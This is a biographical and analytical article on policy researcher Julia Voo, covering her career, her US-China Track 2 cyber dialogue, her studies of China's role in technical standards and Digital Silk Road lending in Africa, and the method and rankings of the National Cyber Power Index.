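# Julia Voo: career and research on China's technology policy and national cyber power

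## Who is Julia Voo, and what posts has she held?

Julia Voo is a British policy researcher who studies China's technology policy and how states use cyberspace for national ends. She is best known for leading the team behind the National Cyber Power Index, a ranking of 30 countries that Harvard's Belfer Center published in 2020 and 2022. Her contributor biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, describes it as the first systematic measure of comprehensive cyber power for 30 countries. She has also written on the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, and on China's role in setting technical standards. The Financial Times, the Economist, BBC World News and Wired have carried her research or commentary.

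The terms "technical standard" and "cyber power" recur throughout Voo's work. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products and networks from different makers work together. Wi-Fi, for example, lets one company's phone connect to another company's router. The index team defines cyber power as a state's effective use of cyber capabilities to achieve its national objectives. Voo herself can use the term more loosely. In BAE Systems' *Julia Voo’s take on technology influence* (2023), an interview with Miriam Howe, she treated cyber power as an organising concept, a strategy, a race and a competition.

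### Plymouth and Beijing

Voo comes from Plymouth, in south-west England, and has a bachelor's degree in international affairs and a master's in global security and development from Plymouth University. The Belfer Center listed both degrees, without years, when it announced her appointment at Harvard.

She lived in Beijing for seven years and worked there for the EU Delegation (the European Union's diplomatic mission to China), the British Embassy, and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a research centre that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, ran with Tsinghua University. Her public biographies give no dates for the separate posts, but they list the Beijing years before Harvard, where she completed a one-year master's degree in 2019. She therefore probably arrived in Beijing in about 2011 and left in 2018.

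The embassy post did the most to set the direction of Voo's later research. There she covered China's policy on cyber issues and artificial intelligence, focusing more on its commercial consequences than its military ones. Her brief also included technical standards and other trade questions, according to SICW's *Moderator*, a speaker biography from Singapore International Cyber Week. Standards affect trade because a company whose equipment does not meet a market's standard must redesign it or stay out. A company whose own technology becomes the standard starts with an advantage and may collect patent fees from its rivals.

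In *Julia Voo*, an interview for the British branch of Women in International Security (WIIS UK), she traced her interest in standards to this job. She called them "esoteric, complex agreements that shape future technologies" and said she had spent the better part of a decade studying them and the agencies that set them. She recalled that the topic bored other people to tears when she started, but governments had since begun to pay attention because standards had become part of the competition between great powers.

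Voo also worked for the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, which chose her to help deliver a G8 summit. The Belfer Center mentioned this alongside her Beijing posts but gave no year. The summit was almost certainly the one held at Lough Erne in Northern Ireland in 2013, the only G8 summit Britain hosted in the period when she is likely to have lived in China.

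Outside her paid work, Voo led the Beijing chapter of Young China Watchers, a network for people early in China-related careers. She co-founded its mentorship programme, which the network ran with the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center and colleges in London. When WIIS UK later asked her about the difficulties of her field, she named its lack of diversity, citing the small number of women and of people from different cultural and ethnic backgrounds, and the narrow range of disciplines. She believes that cyber policy draws on sociology, psychology, economics and politics as well as engineering, and that governments that train only programmers and security specialists will be short of people who can handle the rest.

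### The Belfer Center and its two cyber programmes

Voo then took the mid-career Master in Public Administration at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's graduate school of public policy. She graduated in 2019 and stayed on at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the school's research centre for security, technology and foreign policy. The centre's director at the time was Ash Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, and its co-director was Eric Rosenbach, who had overseen cyber policy at the Department of Defense.

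In the autumn of 2019 the Belfer Center named Voo research director of its new China Cyber Policy Initiative. It named heads for two other cyber programmes at the same time. Maria Barsallo Lynch took over the Defending Digital Democracy Project, which helped American election officials prepare for hacking and disinformation, and Lauren Zabierek, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, became executive director of the Cyber Project.

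The Cyber Project and the China initiative are easy to confuse, partly because the Cyber Project for a time ran work that later belonged to the initiative. The Cyber Project was the centre's general programme on cybersecurity. Its staff studied how the United States could strengthen its defences without stifling innovation or curtailing privacy, and how it could shape international rules and deal with allies and adversaries, according to Sharon Wilke's *Charting Cyber's Future*, a Belfer Center newsletter article from winter 2019–20. A good part of the international work concerned Russia. The project worked with the Elbe Group, which brings Americans and Russians together once a year, and later collaborated on *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021), a paper on whether the two countries needed "rules of the road" for cyber operations and could agree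 on any.

The China Cyber Policy Initiative dealt with a single country. It had two aims, to promote talks between Americans and Chinese on cyber issues and to assess what China could do in cyberspace, what it intended, and what might follow for others. Voo's job covered both. She led the talks, and she directed a research programme for which the centre announced three products:

- a map of China's Digital Silk Road, meant to put growing Chinese influence over the world's internet infrastructure in context;
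- a framework for measuring the cyber power of states, which became the National Cyber Power Index;
- a timeline and map of diplomatic alliances in cyberspace, to show how much influence the United States and China each had and how this was changing.

All three follow from Voo's view that the American debate about China's cyber activity had too little context. She wanted an evidence base that would help policymakers and companies find areas for collaboration as well as manage risk. She also urged officials, journalists and the public to develop deep expertise on China instead of paying attention only to the friction in the news.

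### The Track 2 dialogue

Voo led "U.S.-China: Controlling Confrontation in Cyberspace", a Track 2 dialogue. Track 1 refers to formal negotiations between governments. In a Track 2 dialogue, scholars, business people and retired officials or officers discuss the same matters without representing their governments. Because nothing they say commits a state, they can try out proposals or explain how their side would probably react in a crisis, then share what they learn with people in office. However, both governments can ignore what the group agrees on.

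Harvard's partner was the China Institute for International Strategic Studies, a Beijing think tank with long-standing ties to the Chinese military. The two institutions set out to discuss the risks of cyber conflict and develop policy recommendations for both countries. Explaining the concern behind the project in 2019, Carter said that both states had a great deal of power in cyberspace and that "inadvertent conflict" was more likely without proper dialogue.

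The best-documented session is the second working group, which met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 2019. The fullest account is a press release by Voo, one of the organisers, titled *Belfer Center Convenes U.S.-China Cyber Security Working Group* and dated 3 May 2019. The twenty participants included former government and military officials, academics, and representatives of technology companies from both countries. They worked through a fictitious crisis in which a third party launched a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and each side discussed what its government and companies would do. Making the attacker a third party suits Carter's concern, because it is often hard to tell quickly who is behind an intrusion, and a government under attack might blame its main rival for what someone else did.

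The group also discussed artificial intelligence, intellectual property theft, supply chain security and the position of the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei. Other topics were frameworks for arms control and ways to limit the spread of malware over the dark web. The organisers planned further meetings in Shanghai in August and in Cambridge in November. A grant from the Harvard Global Institute and the university president's office paid for the work.

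The organisers chose malware as the topic on which to seek a concrete result. Before the Shanghai meeting, Voo's team was to begin designing a joint framework for stability in cyberspace, with the spread of malware as a shared concern on which the two sides might cooperate. The choice makes sense because criminals who buy malicious code can use it against Chinese targets as easily as American ones. But the framework does not seem to have been published. By the winter, the Belfer Center reported that the project had held meetings in both countries, but it did not mention any agreed text. It is hard to judge whether the talks changed anyone's mind in Washington or Beijing, since Track 2 talks are meant largely to influence people in private, and that influence seldom appears in public records.

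Biographies of Voo disagree about who sat on the Chinese side. SICW describes the dialogue as one between the United States and the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, while Harvard consistently named the institute. SICW's description has some basis, because the Chinese group at the April meeting included a general, Hao Yeli, whom the Belfer Center identified in a photograph in *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals*. Harvard's version is still more accurate, because the institute was the formal partner and the meeting was unofficial, even with military people present. SICW's wording could suggest that Voo had negotiated with the Chinese military on behalf of the United States, which she had not.

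The sources also disagree on dates. According to ChinaFile, Voo led the dialogue from 2018 to 2020, but Harvard announced her research directorship only in autumn 2019, after she graduated. Most of the discrepancy arises from treating the dialogue and the China initiative as one post. The dialogue began under the Cyber Project, before the initiative had a director, and a May 2019 press release already listed Voo as research director of the talks. That autumn, the centre announced her appointment as head of the new initiative, which then took over the dialogue. If she began leading the talks in 2018, she did so as a student, in the first half of her master's year. This is quite possible, since the April 2019 meeting was already the second, but no document from 2018 confirms it.

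### From Harvard to HP and the IISS

Voo was still research director in April 2020, when NüVoices (2020) interviewed her on its podcast about Chinese influence on technical standards, the Digital Silk Road and the Track 2 talks. Later that year she became a Cyber Fellow at the Belfer Center, a post she held until 2023, according to SICW. As a fellow, she continued to lead the team that produced the index.

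During the fellowship, Voo also worked at HP Inc., the American maker of computers and printers. SICW gives her title there as Director for Cybersecurity and Technology Policy, while *Julia Voo*, a short profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives it as Global Lead for Cyber Security and Technology Policy and Strategy. These may be successive titles or two versions of one, and neither organisation dates the job. Voo told WIIS UK that her work at HP included arguing for better national cybersecurity standards and for a more nuanced understanding of what technology companies contribute to cyber resilience, the ability to keep operating through an attack and recover from it. She had first encountered the subject as a trade official. HP sells equipment covered by such standards, so it had a commercial interest in how governments wrote them. Voo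 described a comparative study of how Britain, the United States and China try to influence international standards as a personal research project, separate from her HP job.

During these years she also had research affiliations at three universities:

- At Oxford, she was affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity, including those from advanced AI, until it closed in 2024.
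- At Leiden, her affiliation was with the Hague Program for Cyber Norms, where researchers study the rules that states follow, or ought to follow, in cyberspace. RUSI lists her as a visiting fellow of the Hague Program for International Cyber Security, apparently the same programme under a later name.
- At Johns Hopkins, it was with the China-Africa Research Initiative, a centre for the study of economic relations between China and African countries.

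RUSI also lists her as a member of the Corporate Leaders Program at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. None of these biographies includes dates for the affiliations or details of her work under each.

Voo then joined the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London-based think tank on defence and international security. She is Senior Fellow for Cyber Power and Future Conflict at its Asian office in Singapore, and leads the research programme of the same name. The exact date of the move is unclear, but BAE Systems still introduced her as a Harvard fellow in April 2023, which suggests that she changed jobs that year or later. The programme was active by October 2024, when Naicker (2024), in *Redefining state influence in cyberspace*, reported the trial release of its Cyber Power Matrix, a study of how states use cyberspace to pursue strategic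 aims. SICW's undated biography lists her in the IISS post, and there is no sign that she had left it by late 2026.

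## What did her research find about China's technology strategy?

Voo's main findings on China come from two studies from 2021, when she was a Cyber Fellow at the Belfer Center. With Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, she examined China's role in setting technical standards. With Henry Tugendhat, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, she examined whether African countries that borrowed from China for telecoms projects also backed Chinese proposals at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Both studies found a serious Chinese effort, but less evidence of Chinese control than many Western accounts had assumed.

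### How standards arise and why they pay

Voo and Creemers (2021) explain in *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* that a technical standard can come about in two ways. Sometimes so many people buy a product that its design becomes the standard in practice. More often, engineers negotiate a detailed specification in a specialised organisation. More than 200 such bodies work on information and communication technology. In the ITU only governments vote, but companies and technical experts run most of the others. These include 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the protocols that carry internet traffic.

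A company whose patented technology becomes part of a standard can spend the licence fees on research for the next generation of technology. Standards also lock buyers in, because an operator that has built its network around one technology tends to buy compatible equipment later. *State Influence and Technical Standards*, published in Kennedy School Review, quotes a saying in Chinese industry that ranks companies that make standards above those that make only technology or products.

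These rewards depend on people using the standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that if an industry does not find a standard useful, its main companies will ignore it and build things differently. Voo and Creemers give Betamax, MiniDisc and FireWire as examples of technologies that had standards but still lost in the market.

China has also failed to spread some of its own standards. In 2006 its State Council, the national cabinet, declared that it wanted to turn Chinese technology standards into international ones, but neither TD-SCDMA, a mobile standard, nor WAPI, a rival to Wi-Fi, took off abroad. Choosing between WAPI and Wi-Fi is an engineering decision that can have political consequences, because Wi-Fi performs slightly worse but protects privacy better.

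Beijing has since tried to improve its position. It subsidises research and patent applications, uses government purchasing to support Chinese technology, promotes Chinese nationals for senior posts in standards bodies, and sponsors and hosts those bodies' conferences. It also pays companies for filing a standards application, whether or not anyone adopts the standard. Voo and Creemers doubted the value of these payments because they reward quantity over quality and may lead companies to chase grants instead of improving their technology.

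### What the counts show

Voo and Creemers gathered figures from several standards bodies to see how far the effort had got. The ITU members they counted are companies, universities and other organisations, which take part alongside governments but cannot vote. The joint subcommittees belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop information technology standards together.

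| Measure | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ITU telecommunications members, all types | 70 | United States 86, Japan 39 |
| Joint ISO/IEC subcommittees led, January 2020 | 0 of 22 | United States 7, Japan 5 |
| 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs, December 2012 | 9 of 53 | – |
| 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs, December 2017 | 11 of 58 | – |
| Work items with Chinese editors in one ITU question on visual surveillance | 12 of 12 | – |

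The American lead in ITU membership came entirely from associates, which may join only one of the agency's study groups, the committees that prepare its standards. Among members with access to every study group, China had 46 and the United States 41. In 3GPP, by contrast, the Chinese share of senior posts rose only from 17 to 19 per cent in five years, while Huawei became a leader in mobile technology.

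ITU study groups organise their work into official questions, and small teams of editors draft the documents that answer them. One question, on visual systems and services, had 12 drafts under way, including requirements for face recognition in surveillance systems. Chinese editors were responsible for all 12. Voo and Creemers accepted that this gave Chinese companies and agencies a prominent role in framing the subject, but added that a draft does not automatically become a standard.

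Voo and Creemers argue more broadly that membership is not the same as influence. Chairs and vice-chairs carry more weight than ordinary members, and in key ITU working groups Korea and Japan outweighed China. The main bodies also work by consensus. ITU study groups need agreement among governments, and when 3GPP members cannot agree, a proposal needs 71 per cent of the vote. A country or company can therefore submit many proposals and still fail to get one past determined opponents. Chinese delegates had submitted more written proposals to the ITU over the previous decade than those of any other country, with South Korea close behind, but Voo and Creemers treat this as a measure of effort rather than influence.

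The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, later made a similar objection in *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), calling counts of committee posts and proposals the wrong way to measure influence. The objection also applies to low counts, so the fact that China chaired no joint subcommittees does not prove that it was weak there. A better test would be how many Chinese proposals became standards that companies then used, but Voo and Creemers had no figures for that.

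The highest posts are even harder to interpret. Chinese nationals led the ITU, ISO and IEC at various times in the decade before the study. The most controversial was Zhao Houlin, the ITU's secretary-general, who signed a letter of intent on cooperation with the Belt and Road Initiative and defended Huawei against American accusations. Some critics saw this as corruption. Voo and Creemers noted that the ITU has a mandate to connect poorer countries, where China had supplied much of the equipment, and that Zhao could have been defending the ITU's own work on 5G. He had worked at the agency since 1986. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him when he left at the end of 2022.

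China was almost absent from the bodies that govern the internet. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses and domain names, had had only one Chinese board member. Voo and Creemers could only guess why. Chinese companies may have seen little commercial gain in taking part, or Beijing may have been content with how these bodies worked or hoped to move their work elsewhere.

### Two test cases: 5G and New IP

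China's greatest success in standards came with 5G, and Voo and Creemers credited it mostly to Huawei. By one estimate, Huawei's share of declared patents rose from about 10 per cent for 4G to about 15 per cent for 5G, ahead of Samsung at 13 per cent and ZTE, another Chinese company, at 12. Huawei had also sent 3,098 engineers to 3GPP's 5G meetings and made 19,473 submissions, both more than any competitor.

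State subsidies and a protected home market helped, but Voo and Creemers did not think a company could reach this position by cheating alone. They also warned against reading too much into the patent totals. Patents differ in importance, and some analysts considered Huawei's more peripheral than those of Qualcomm, Nokia or Ericsson. Most of the patents behind 5G belonged to South Korean, European and American companies. A phone or network can also use Huawei's patented technology without containing any Huawei equipment.

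They thought Western observers were most wrong about New IP. Between September 2019 and May 2020, Huawei, Chinese state-owned operators, universities and the industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on this new internet protocol, arguing that the existing one, TCP/IP, would be too slow for uses such as driverless cars and remote surgery. In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that China wanted to reinvent the internet and that the design included a "shut-up command" that would let a central point cut off an address.

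Voo and Creemers, drawing on the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, found serious factual errors in this report. Huawei had asked the ITU to start research, and its technical paper was far too thin to serve as a standard. Even a finished standard would have spread slowly. For example, the IETF accepted IPv6, the current version of the Internet Protocol, in draft in 1998 but did not ratify it as a full standard until 2017, and by January 2021 only a third of visits to Google's network used it. They also noted that the Chinese government already censors, monitors and shuts down traffic very effectively on the existing internet.

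They took the choice of venue more seriously. The IETF normally handles internet protocols, and bringing the proposal to the ITU instead could well have been an attempt to move the work to a body where states have more power.

### Risks and recommendations

New IP supports the wider complaint by Voo and Creemers that people assert the risks of Chinese standards-setting more often than they demonstrate them. Several safeguards limit Beijing's ability to withhold a technology on which a standard depends, which is a common fear. A patent discloses how an invention works, standards bodies routinely require owners to license essential patents on fair terms, and a government facing an export ban could issue a compulsory licence. Another fear is that Chinese companies vote as a bloc, which American institutions had accused European companies of doing not long before.

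Voo and Creemers described the most serious charge, that China uses standards to export digital authoritarianism, as tenuous. Western-led bodies also develop technology that governments can use for surveillance. For example, a joint ISO/IEC group led by the American National Standards Institute had published 131 standards on biometrics. This weakens the idea that China is a special case, but it does little to address broader concerns about surveillance standards.

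The two authors wanted European governments to fund standards bodies properly, host more of their meetings, help delegations from poorer countries attend, and set up a unit to monitor standards work with security implications. Because a standard is not a law, Europe could still ban products that followed a Chinese AI ethics standard if that standard permitted discrimination. The authors also thought governments should focus on standards that need to be universal. The internet would break apart without common addressing, but countries can use different plug sockets, and Europe and China could have different face recognition standards without disrupting anyone's network.

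Voo had already called for "a proactive approach to technical standards" by the United States in the subtitle of *Shaping Global Technology Governance*, a 2020 paper listed on the University of Pennsylvania's *Technology* page. So although she was sceptical about the threat, she also believed that Western governments had neglected technical standards for too long.

### Loans and support in Africa

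At the ITU, where each member state has one vote, African countries can cast up to 54. Many observers suspected that China was using the Digital Silk Road to win those votes. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describe a version of this in which China exports technology to developing countries, often with predatory loans, and its standards gain worldwide influence once enough countries have adopted the technology. Tugendhat and Voo (2021) tested one step in this process in *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance*.

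They first had to work out what the Digital Silk Road was. Chinese policy documents gave no budget, timetable or list of members. Chinese media had reported agreements with 16 countries, but the only two African Belt and Road memoranda that researchers had obtained, from Algeria and Sudan, did not mention it. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) had described it more as a brand for almost any Chinese technology business abroad than as an identifiable set of projects.

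Tugendhat and Voo therefore used loans as a stand-in. Of 142 Chinese loans for projects such as fibre networks, data centres and video surveillance, they kept the 90 that had led to completed or continuing work, since lenders often announce loans that never lead to a project. They compared the borrowers with the African countries that had supported New IP in writing. In July 2020 ten of these supporters submitted a joint statement to the ITU study group on future networks, and the same ten plus Burundi submitted an identical one to another group. It was the only time in 11 years that a group of African countries had directly backed a Chinese proposal in the future networks group. South Sudan and Tanzania had never submitted anything there before.

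Tugendhat and Voo were surprised to find that Chinese lenders provided $8.95 billion for African technology projects from 2000 to 2014 but only $1.74 billion from 2015, when the Digital Silk Road began, to 2018. They suggested that the initiative might be largely a new name for existing business. Huawei's share of the lending rose from 35 to 71 per cent, while ZTE's fell from 44 per cent to nothing.

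The drop is smaller than these totals suggest, because the first covers 15 years and the second only four. The annual average fell from about $600 million to $435 million. Ethiopia alone borrowed just over $3.5 billion, all in the earlier period, and without it the average rises from about $360 million to $435 million. The sum of the two periods also differs from the printed overall total by about $450 million, with no explanation. The data show that heavy lending came before the Digital Silk Road, but not that lending to the typical African borrower collapsed after 2015.

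Tugendhat and Voo concluded that lending and support had very little relationship. By their count, eight of the ten signatories had taken Chinese technology loans, but most borrowers did not sign. Ethiopia, by far the largest borrower, stayed silent.

A fuller comparison points the same way, but less clearly. The paper's loan charts list 32 African borrowers, including Côte d'Ivoire, which the text says had no loans. Nine of those 32 signed the statement, compared with one of the other 22 African countries. Borrowers therefore signed more often, but most African countries never submitted anything to the study group. Among the 18 that did, nine of the ten signatories had borrowed, and so had six of the eight that did not sign. With numbers this small, the difference is almost no evidence that loans brought support.

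The study has other limits, several of which the authors acknowledged. It relied on written statements rather than votes, so it may have missed governments that supported New IP without saying so. Loans are only a small part of Chinese technology business in Africa, where large operators can often buy equipment outright. The study also leaves out how African countries responded to Western proposals. Even a close match between loans and support would not have proved that the loans caused the support.

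Tugendhat and Voo thought the most likely explanation was that many African governments liked what China was offering. In a shorter policy brief, they noted that North American and European technology companies dominate the IETF, while the ITU gives a country with no large technology companies the same vote as the United States. Some governments may also have wanted more control over the internet. Nigeria, one of the signatories, banned Twitter in June 2021. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no direct evidence of what the governments were thinking.

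### The alarmed reading and the evidence since

Other analysts have drawn darker conclusions from much the same facts. The Day One Project's *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* describes payments for proposals as part of an aggressive and effective campaign, whereas Voo and Creemers thought they were probably wasteful. It also says that Beijing coerces Chinese companies into voting together. *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies* warns that Chinese-held leadership posts could, at worst, lead to standards that make the network a tool for surveillance.

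Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes a US congressional commission's warning that China could research vulnerabilities in connected devices and lock them in through international standards. Voo and Creemers expected the other engineers involved in setting standards to catch obviously insecure designs. That is a reasonable safeguard against crude flaws, but subtle ones might get through, and their study did not examine whether any had.

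The alarmed reading of New IP has held up less well. StandICT.eu (2023), a European project on standards, still described New IP as a more hierarchical internet that would ease state control and censorship. Tugendhat and Voo expected an ITU assembly to decide in March 2022 whether to study the idea. It is unclear how the assembly dealt with it, but New IP did not become an international standard, and the internet still runs on TCP/IP. Voo and Creemers had said that any standard with such controls was highly unlikely to be accepted. The outcome fits their view that the system is robust, but the United States, Britain and other Western governments had strongly opposed New IP, and the alarm may have helped prompt that opposition.

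More recent work partly supports both sides. The German Marshall Fund (2026) found that China was still expanding its influence across standards bodies through state-backed industrial policy and coordinated participation, and urged like-minded countries to respond together. This continues the trend Voo and Creemers described and gives more reason to check their claim that China was not decisive in any major body. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, agrees with Voo and Creemers that standards bodies have ways to balance national interests against technical quality.

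Voo and Creemers thought Beijing cared far less about exporting a model of digital governance than about helping Chinese companies grow. The evidence has since shifted somewhat against this view. In *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, Carrozza (2025) studied Chinese-language texts and found that official discourse presents the initiative both as a way to connect countries and as a vehicle for cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state should govern its own part of the internet. Official language shows what Beijing wants to be seen promoting, but not whether borrowers adopt the model, and Tugendhat and Voo found little evidence that they do.

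Voo and Creemers told Europe to make poorer countries better offers instead of complaining about China's. Their colleagues in Washington have increasingly written about finance. DFRLab's *Connecting the other half of humanity is the deal of the century* (2025) argues that Chinese lending lets Beijing influence which companies build a network and what technology they use, while American efforts lack resources. The Atlantic Council's *Financing the future of connectivity* (2026) proposes that the US International Development Finance Corporation, the government's overseas investment agency, make closing the digital divide an explicit part of its mandate and take on more risk.

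## How does the National Cyber Power Index work, and who built it?

While Voo was studying China's role in technical standards, she also led a team that tried to compare the cyber power of 30 states. The project began with a one-off conversation, she recalled in *Julia Voo and the National Cyber Power Index*, a podcast episode from the security company AttackIQ. The team explained its thinking in the Belfer Center's *Reconceptualizing Cyber Power* in April 2020, five months before it published a ranking.

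Commentators at the time often called China, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States cyber superpowers without explaining what a country had to be able to do to earn the title. Many people simply equated cyber power with destructive attacks. Voo's team thought this too narrow. They agreed with sceptics that cyber weapons cannot win a war on their own, but pointed out that states mostly use cyber means outside war, in economic and social competition. From national strategies and a record of state-sponsored operations since 2005, they identified eight objectives that states pursue by cyber means:

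- monitoring domestic groups;
- strengthening national cyber defences;
- controlling information at home and abroad;
- collecting foreign intelligence for national security;
- building up domestic industry, especially in technology;
- destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure;
- shaping international cyber norms and technical standards;
- amassing wealth, for example through ransomware or by stealing cryptocurrency.

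In April the industrial objective covered only the theft of foreign intellectual property. By September the team had widened it to include legal methods such as funding research. They looked at Bitcoin withdrawals, mining statistics and scams to measure wealth but could not find usable data, so they left it out of the 2020 scores and added it in 2022.

### The authors

*National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) had six authors, four of whom worked outside Harvard. Irfan Hemani headed security, strategy and international work in the British government's cyber security policy team, and Daniel Cassidy was a strategy and crisis management expert in the same government. Simon Jones was director of information at Massachusetts' energy and environment office. Winnona DeSombre worked in the private sector, researching hacking threats. All four were also non-resident fellows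 at Harvard's Belfer Center, where Anina Schwarzenbach was a postdoctoral fellow and Voo ran the China Cyber Policy Initiative.

The Belfer Center says the initiative was active only from 2019 to 2020, so the second edition, *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, appeared under the centre's Cyber Project. Its three authors, Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), thanked Schwarzenbach for helping to calculate the ranking and DeSombre for comments on drafts. By then Hemani was a deputy director for cyber policy at Britain's digital ministry, and Cassidy had moved to a consultancy called Dartkite.

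Eric Rosenbach, the Belfer Center's co-director, mentored the team and wrote a foreword to each edition. In both he called their model the best so far for measuring cyber power. His Pentagon experience gives this some weight, but he was also praising his own centre's work. Two of the six original authors worked for the British government, and the UK came third in their ranking. There is no sign that they favoured it, but the authors described their intent scores as partly subjective.

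### From indicators to a score

For each objective, the team scored each country's capability and intent. It used 27 capability indicators in 2020 and 29 in 2022, including broadband speed, malware infection rates, the number of large technology firms, military cyber staff and the number of cyberattacks that outside observers have attributed to the state.

These indicators come in different units, so the team put them on a common scale with a method called min-max normalisation. The country with the lowest value gets 0, the country with the highest gets 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion:

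rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose the slowest broadband among the 30 countries runs at 20 megabits per second and the fastest at 120. A country at 70 would score 0.5. For indicators where a higher number is worse, such as infection rates, the team reversed the scale. It then averaged the indicators relevant to each objective and expressed the result out of 100. Some indicators help with one objective and hurt another. A large online population, for example, makes domestic monitoring easier but gives attackers more targets.

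The intent score runs from 0 to 1. In 2020 the team used 32 indicators, drawn mostly from official documents and statements. They checked whether a country's cyber strategy covered the objective, how detailed and recent the strategy was, whether it had been funded, and whether the armed forces or intelligence agencies acknowledged the relevant capability. This evidence supplied half of the score, and attributed attacks supplied the other half. A state got full marks for the second half if the Council on Foreign Relations' database linked it to at least one operation that served the objective between 2015 and the end of 2019. The team reasoned that such operations are secret, so a state caught once has probably carried out others. Their list of scoring questions seems to omit the attack rule for the defence and norms objectives.

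The team then multiplied each country's capability for an objective by its intent, reasoning that a state will not make full use of a capability for a purpose it cares little about. For example, a hypothetical country A with a capability of 60 and an intent of 0.3 would score 18, while country B with a capability of 40 and an intent of 0.8 would score 32, ranking higher despite its lower capability. Finally, the team added up the scores for all the objectives, weighting them equally.

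Because the index multiplies intent by capability, a country with no visible intent to pursue an objective scores zero on it, whatever its capability. In 2020, 13 countries, including Singapore and Switzerland, appear to have scored zero for intent on destructive attacks. The index then adds up the scores for all the objectives, so it rewards breadth, which the authors call comprehensiveness. A country that excels at two objectives and ignores the rest can finish below one that is average at everything.

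### The two rankings

| Rank | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China |
| 3 | United Kingdom | Russia |
| 4 | Russia | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Netherlands | Australia |
| 6 | France | Netherlands |
| 7 | Germany | South Korea |
| 8 | Canada | Vietnam |
| 9 | Japan | France |
| 10 | Australia | Iran |

Rosenbach stressed China's second place in the 2020 results. He told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that many Americans would expect Britain, France and Israel to be ahead of China, but that China was "almost at a peer level with the U.S."

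The largest changes in 2022 were lower in the ranking. South Korea rose from 16th to 7th and Vietnam from 20th to 8th. Voo and colleagues also reported that Iran had climbed from 22nd to 10th and Ukraine from 29th to 12th, but the chart in the 2020 edition puts Iran 23rd and Ukraine 25th. That chart shows only 29 countries because it leaves out North Korea. Adding North Korea could move Ukraine down by one place at most, and it could not explain Iran's higher position. The general picture is the same with the 2020 chart's figures, although Ukraine's rise is 13 places instead of 17. The 2022 edition's table puts South Korea 7th and Vietnam 8th, but its full chart reverses them, which doesn't affect the general picture either.

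Vietnam's results show how much intent can affect a country's overall rank. Its capability stayed roughly level, according to the authors, while its intent rank rose from 16th to 3rd. On the 2022 charts it had the lowest defence capability of the 30 states and the second-lowest commercial capability, yet it finished in the top ten overall.

Attacks attributed to states probably explain much of this. On commercial intent, Vietnam rose from near the bottom in 2020 to third in 2022, and the top five were China, Russia, Vietnam, Iran and North Korea. Western governments and security companies have accused all five of hacking, but as a group they are not the governments best known for plans to support their technology industries. Vietnam also gained from the new wealth objective, on which only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored at all.

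The authors warned readers not to treat the second edition as a simple continuation of the first, or a fall in rank as a loss of power. China ranked first for defence capability in 2020 and second-to-last in 2022. On domestic surveillance capability, the United States fell from first to 19th, while Vietnam rose from 27th to second. No country changes that much in two years, so most of the movement must come from the team's revised indicators and new data. Comparing the two editions is therefore a poor way to judge which countries are gaining or losing cyber power.

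### Objections and the authors' replies

Israel's ranking drew the quickest complaints. It came 11th in 2020 and 19th in 2022, despite its long-standing reputation as one of the most skilled cyber powers. Voo and colleagues called the result an anomaly and attributed it partly to secrecy, since they used only public sources and Israel runs much of its cyber programme covertly. They expected the same problem with Iran and North Korea. They also argued that a state needs political will and resources to pursue an objective, and that published strategies are a sign of both.

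Secrecy is only part of the explanation. In 2020 Israel ranked fourth on foreign intelligence and sixth on destructive attacks, but 23rd on defence and 25th on domestic surveillance. People who object are thinking of Israel's spying and attacks, and the index did rank it highly for those. This is a reasonable defence of the 2020 result, but it works less well for 2022, when Israel dropped from fifth to second-last on intent to control information. That drop is hard to explain by anything Israel did.

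Missing data cause a related problem. The team filled every gap with an estimate based on similar countries or related indicators. For North Korea in 2020, it asked experts to judge many of the capabilities. In 2022 it estimated the number of military cyber staff for nine states, including Ukraine and Vietnam. The team disclosed these estimates and said that it left out any indicator with real data for fewer than 21 of the 30 states. But it included the size of the national standards body, which it estimated for ten states, including China and Russia. That left real figures for only 20 states, which is below the team's own minimum.

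Many indicators also count more than once. In 2020, attributed attacks counted towards capability for five objectives, and high-tech exports for four. The authors defended this by arguing that one capability can serve several purposes. They also reported that weighting each capability equally made no substantial difference to the ranking, but they did not print those results.

Attacks are a more serious problem because they count towards both of the scores that the index multiplies. One attributed operation raises a state's intent score, and the number of operations raises its capability score. A state whose hackers are often caught can therefore outrank one whose hackers are never noticed. The rule also gives odd results for commerce. In 2020, a country that built up its industry only by legal means could get at most half marks for intent, because the other half required an attack. This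 limit did not apply to China, Iran and North Korea, the three states the team linked to industrial espionage. Iran ranked second on commercial intent, ahead of Britain and Japan.

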